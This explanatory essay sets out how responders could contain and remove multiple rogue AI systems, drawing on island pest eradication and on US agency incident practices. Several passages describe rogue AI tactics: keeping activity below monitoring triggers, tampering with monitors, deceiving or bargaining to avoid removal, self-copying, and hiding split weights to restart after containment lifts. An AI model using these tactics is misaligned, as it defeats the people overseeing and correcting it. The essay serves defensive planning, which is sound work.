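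Nobody has observed one rogue AI system growing because people removed another, so responders have to infer an order of action from island eradications and police operations against botnets. Advice drawn from those cases is untested on AI systems.

Gruetzemacher sets out the steps for a single incident. Responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks or power. They then neutralise every copy that could start up again. They lift the containment only after that, because lifting it earlier could let the remaining copies restart.

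Because removing one rogue system could let another expand, it suggests containing all of them before neutralising any. Staff on Macquarie Island couldn't freeze the rabbit population while they killed the cats, but an operator may be able to cut a second AI system off from the internet while investigators deal with the first. The order of removal then matters much less, because the second system can't expand when the first is removed.

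### Which system limits which

When responders can't contain every system, the best order depends on how the systems affect each other. Call two of them A and B.

| How A and B affect each other | What removing only A does to B | Order this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| They compete for the same servers or accounts | B grows if it can take over what A held | Both together, or the weaker one first |
| A attacks B or reports it | B grows | Both together, or B first |
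| They share tools, passwords or machines | B weakens | First the one that the other depends on |
| Neither affects the other | Nothing | First the one that would do more harm if left |

The advice to start with the weaker competitor comes from the equations for rats and mice. On an invented island with 188 rats and 250 mice, removing the rats lets the mice increase fourfold, while removing the mice lets the rats increase only to 200. But starting with the weaker AI system leaves the stronger one, which is probably doing more damage, running in the meantime.

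The rule that managers should remove a predator before its prey doesn't apply well to rogue AI systems. It suited the Channel Islands because the pigs there didn't kill foxes. Two rogue AI systems would presumably both harm people directly, much as cats and rats both kill birds, and the model of cats and rats supports removing both at once.

Investigators could work out which row applies from records showing which machines and accounts each system uses and whether either deletes the other. In October 2026 the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise companies to check whether similar agents took part in an incident or got past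 the same controls. That could reveal a second system, but only among the company's own agents.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies' list of what to monitor leaves out identity records, such as access tokens and permissions. A deployed agent acts using these tokens and permissions, so the records would also be a good place to see two systems using the same stolen account.

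A small experiment would give better evidence. Responders could shut A down on some networks, leave it running on others, and see whether B spreads faster where A is gone, much as researchers compared treated and untreated forests in New Zealand. But the test would warn A and take time. If B doubles every week, responders will have four times as much of it to remove after a two-week test. The test therefore makes sense only if B is growing slowly or if choosing the wrong order would do serious harm.

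### One measure for all of them

If one measure reaches every system, responders don't need to know which systems limit the others. Macquarie's managers used one bait against rabbits, rats and mice. The nearest equivalents for AI are patching a weakness that all the systems exploit, revoking the passwords and access tokens they use, and cutting off their computing power.

Patching also keeps a rival from taking over machines freed by the removal, so responders should patch them during the removal, not afterward.

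Revoking credentials can stop agents on many machines at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes companies experimenting with switches that block one agent's credentials or a whole account, because a powerful system runs on many computers and has "no single plug to pull". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. They also thought methods for revoking credentials needed more work.

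A measure that affects several systems can still release one of them if it hits another much harder. In the competition model, bait that halved the rats' carrying capacity and cut the mice's by a fifth doubled the number of mice. Suppose A rents cloud servers under false names and B runs mostly on hijacked office computers. A cloud shutdown would then hit A much harder and release B, as the bait released the mice. Before using a measure, responders should estimate what share of each system it would reach.

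Broad measures also affect people unconnected to the incident. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more of their systems than necessary. The temptation to do so is stronger with several rogue systems, because a wide shutdown looks like the safe choice when nobody knows where they all are.

The broadest measure would be shutting down the internet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in allied countries. But a capable AI system could bypass them by using numerical addresses directly. Even a complete shutdown would only contain a rogue system, and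 people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

### How long can a rival be left?

If responders have to act in sequence, the gap should be short compared with the time in which the remaining system doubles. Suppose B doubles every week once A is gone. If responders move against B one week later, it is twice as large. If they wait four weeks, it is 16 times as large. In general,

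```
growth during the gap = 2^(gap / doubling time)
```

| Gap between operations | B doubles every day | B doubles every week | B doubles every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.03 times |
| 1 week | 128 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 weeks | Until it runs out of machines | 16 times | 2 times |

Nobody has measured a doubling time for a rogue AI system, so responders would have to estimate it during the incident. The table's figures also hold only if B can keep finding machines, accounts or money. If A was never limiting B, B was already growing at this rate. In that case the delay does just as much harm, but removing A didn't cause it.

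Some recent response times would be far too long if a system doubled weekly. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach there after 84 days. Neither case involved a growing population of agents, but at that rate one agent would become 4,096 in 84 days.

Criminals with AI tools already move much faster than that. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic that found attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. If a rogue system moved as fast, responders who waited until after the first operation to plan the second would always be late.

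They can shorten the gap by preparing both operations before starting either, much as the turkey hunters on Santa Cruz planned every stage in advance. Rushing the first operation would be a poor way to save time, because if it missed a tenth of A's copies and those doubled every week, A would be back to its old size in just over three weeks.

### Keeping old safeguards running

Macquarie Island's rabbits surged after the supply of the virus used to control them failed at almost the same time as the last cats died. The similar mistake with AI would be to let the controls on system B lapse while everyone works on system A. Investigators might be too busy to keep watching B's accounts, or a company might delay a patch until the emergency is over.

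Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, so a company that pauses a whole family of models after an incident may also stop the monitors that run on it. The three agencies advise checking key facts with people and with models from outside the family involved, according to National Law Review. A company that already had outside models in place could also use them to keep monitoring during a pause.

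The agencies also want companies to decide in advance what to shut down if a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Before restarting any agents, operators should test that monitoring, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

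Some safeguards are too disruptive to keep up for long. Gruetzemacher warns that interrupting digital networks for several days could cause severe shortages, and that a power cut could be worse. Responders who start with such a measure have limited time to remove every system before they must restore service. So they should suppress B with measures they can sustain for months, such as blocking accounts and repairing machines, and save the disruptive ones for the days when they are removing agents.

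### Setting triggers in advance

Responders also need to decide beforehand what level of activity by B will trigger action against it. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework in which a company chooses its triggers, such as unusual patterns of use, while preparing for incidents. The further lesson from Christmas Island's tropicbirds is that a trigger should be well below the level of damage managers want to avoid.

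How far below depends on how long the response takes to begin. If responders could cope with at most 8,000 of B's agents, need two weeks to launch an operation, and expect B to double every week, they should start at 2,000:

```
trigger = limit / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)
```

Gruetzemacher proposes a different threshold, under which drastic measures such as network shutdowns become justified when the damage already done is roughly as large as the damage they would cause. This keeps the response in proportion, but it is too late for a system that keeps doubling, so the measures should be compared with the damage still to come. If a shutdown would cost $10 billion, and the damage so far is $5 billion and doubles every week, two more weeks would add $15 billion. The shutdown is then already worthwhile if nothing cheaper will stop the system.

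Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate, escalating steps against a system that actively resists, each authorised by more senior officials than the last. False alarms are the main reason not to automate the widest shutdowns.

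The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that governors should need objective, verifiable findings before they use emergency powers over AI, and that a company's internal warning shouldn't be enough without independent scrutiny. It also calls for limits on how long such powers last. But scrutiny takes time, and a fast-growing system would use that time to spread. Responders can reduce this conflict between scrutiny and speed by acting on weaker evidence when a step is easy and reversible, such as suspending an account, and requiring independent evidence before drastic steps.

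Unlike rats, a rogue AI system might read the monitoring plan and could then keep its visible activity just below the trigger. Responders should therefore rely on records that the agents can't alter. TechRadar's article recommends using logs made by the system an agent is acting on and treating the agent's own account as a claim that needs checking.

### What a rogue system can do that a rabbit can't

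Animals also learn from an attack, as the shooters on Santa Cruz knew, but a turkey could learn only from an attack it was present for. A rogue AI system could learn from the news that responders had shut down another system, even on the other side of the world, and use the time before they acted against it to copy itself or go quiet. A gap between shutdowns is therefore harmful even when the second system isn't growing, so the case for acting against all the systems at once is stronger than it is for invasive species on islands.

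This conflicts with the three agencies' advice that companies notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, and tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. If a second system is still at large, responders could warn victims privately and publish the details after the second operation. The second system could still read the warning if it controls a victim's email account.

A rogue system might also bargain. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained system could use persuasion or deception to avoid removal, and it might offer to help against a rival. Responders should be wary of sparing B in return for information about A. B could gain from A's removal anyway, so its help is poor evidence that it will stay cooperative.

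Another difference is that a rogue system can come back from a stored copy, whereas an island eradication is finished when the last animal dies, provided none can return. The iceplants on Bagaud are a closer comparison, because their seeds can survive in the soil for years after workers pull up the plants. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical system that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program to watch the news. The scattered copy would run very slowly, but the program would restart the system when reports suggested that people were lifting the containment, so a month without activity is weak evidence that the system is gone.

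Responders should therefore search most intensively when the containment is lifted, which is when they will be tempted to stop. They could reconnect one network at a time and watch it before moving to the next. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted safe mode until checks are complete. The agencies recommend "canaries", signals placed where no agent should be, to reveal any that has escaped. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

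Responders should also look for the rogue system's rivals, including any that were too scarce to notice before, just as the dogs on Macquarie searched for rats and mice as well as rabbits.

In some cases, people may have to settle for controlling a rogue system rather than eradicating it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and no company can recall the copies. If a rogue system came from such an open-weight model, people could remove every running copy and still not prevent someone from starting another.

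### Sending one AI system after another

Because open-weight models can't be recalled, most cybersecurity professionals think that only AI can fight rogue AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. This could mean that a bank uses AI to find intruders and block accounts on its own network, which adds no new population to the internet. It could also mean the riskier option that Vermeer considers, a program that spreads by itself through other people's machines.

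Vermeer's two designs for RAND are digital vermin, which would crowd out the rogue system, and a hunter/killer AI, which would delete it. He compares releasing the vermin to introducing an invasive pest. He thinks both designs, though highly speculative, are more likely to work than shutting down the internet worldwide or setting off nuclear explosions in space to knock out electronics.

The record of species released to control pests is mixed. Queensland's cane toads and Marion Island's cats badly harmed native animals, while Australia's prickly pear moth and Macquarie's rabbit viruses reduced their targets without becoming pests themselves. These well-known cases don't show how often such releases fail, but the successes have something in common.

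The moth and the viruses depend on the pest, so they become scarce when the pest does, while toads and cats can thrive without it. Digital vermin would resemble the toads, since any computing power would sustain them. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch but treats it as optional because the rogue system might find and use it.

A hunter could be safer if it ran mainly on data centres that its operators controlled. They could weaken it by switching those data centres off, though they would also have to remove any copies on other machines. Vermeer notes that the hunter might have large amounts of computing power, while the rogue system would have to scrounge for its own. The unsolved problem is that tight human control may leave a hunter too constrained to win, but a hunter with enough freedom to win may be another rogue system. Gruetzemacher agrees that an effective hunter would probably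 need as much freedom as its target.

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher differ on when to use the hunter. In Vermeer's example of a layered strategy, responders release the hunter first and then restrict the internet to stop the rogue system spreading. Gruetzemacher would contain the rogue system first and use the hunter to remove what is left, because a hunter can't quickly cut off power, networks or data centres. Containing first seems better when there are several rogue systems, because it holds all of them at once and limits where the hunter can go if it misbehaves. But the hunter would have trouble reaching disconnected machines, so people might have to install it on them one by one.

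*Environments for killing AIs*, another forum post, proposes that AI systems that have agreed to limit their own growth should join forces against any that breaks the agreement. The Hugging Face attack is discouraging evidence, since no agent on the message board alerted OpenAI. Those agents had made no such agreement, but even with one, people would have to trust the enforcers as well as the agreement.

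A self-spreading hunter or a swarm of vermin would be one more system for responders to remove. Before releasing either, they should have a tested way to remove it and know who will do so. Nobody meets these conditions yet, so releasing one makes sense only if a rogue system threatens a catastrophe and containment has failed.

### Who could act together

The company that runs an agent can usually act fastest. Under the October practices, it would automatically shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they had used. But the practices are voluntary and mainly concern training and testing. A company can pause only its own agents, so if two rogue systems come from different companies, someone else has to coordinate the timing.

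The agencies ask companies to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to specialist offices at NIST and the NSA. Those offices would be well placed to notice that two companies were dealing with connected systems. But if one rogue system took over another company's agents through hidden instructions, that company might not report what the agents did. The agencies count an incident only if an agent's action was "uninstructed", and they treat an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed.

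Organisations outside the AI industry also have a part. Between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents, by TechRadar's count, and about half reached an outside party. Those victims hold logs and can close accounts, but the practices are not written for them. CISA's alert of 30 November is about human criminals using AI tools, but some of its advice would help here too. It urges organisations to decide in advance who may contain an attack, so that nobody has to seek permission while it spreads.

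Governments have started to plan for larger incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response, and the October practices follow from that plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also intends to revise its core guidance, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that misbehave without an attacker. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) called for comprehensive emergency protocols.

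In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack. In the scenario, officials learn only about a week later that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, and until they know who is behind an attack, they can't settle how to approach other countries. If there were two rogue systems, officials could attribute the actions of both to one and stop looking after removing it.

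Gruetzemacher points out that no single country could remove a widespread system without help or without violating another's sovereignty. From the technical side, Vermeer similarly concludes that measures one country could take alone are unlikely to work, and that some could start a war, since nuclear explosions in space would look like the opening of a nuclear attack. Planning responses with partners beforehand gives more options.

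Gruetzemacher wants governments to negotiate protocols in advance for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries. The March 2026 takedown of four botnets in one coordinated operation is a small precedent. A similar agreement for AI would need to settle who can order cloud companies to cut off a customer, how quickly each country can get a court's permission, and who sets the time. If one country needs two weeks longer than the others, a rogue system that doubles weekly could be four times as large there before it is shut down, so the others should wait until every country is ready unless waiting is more dangerous than acting at different times.
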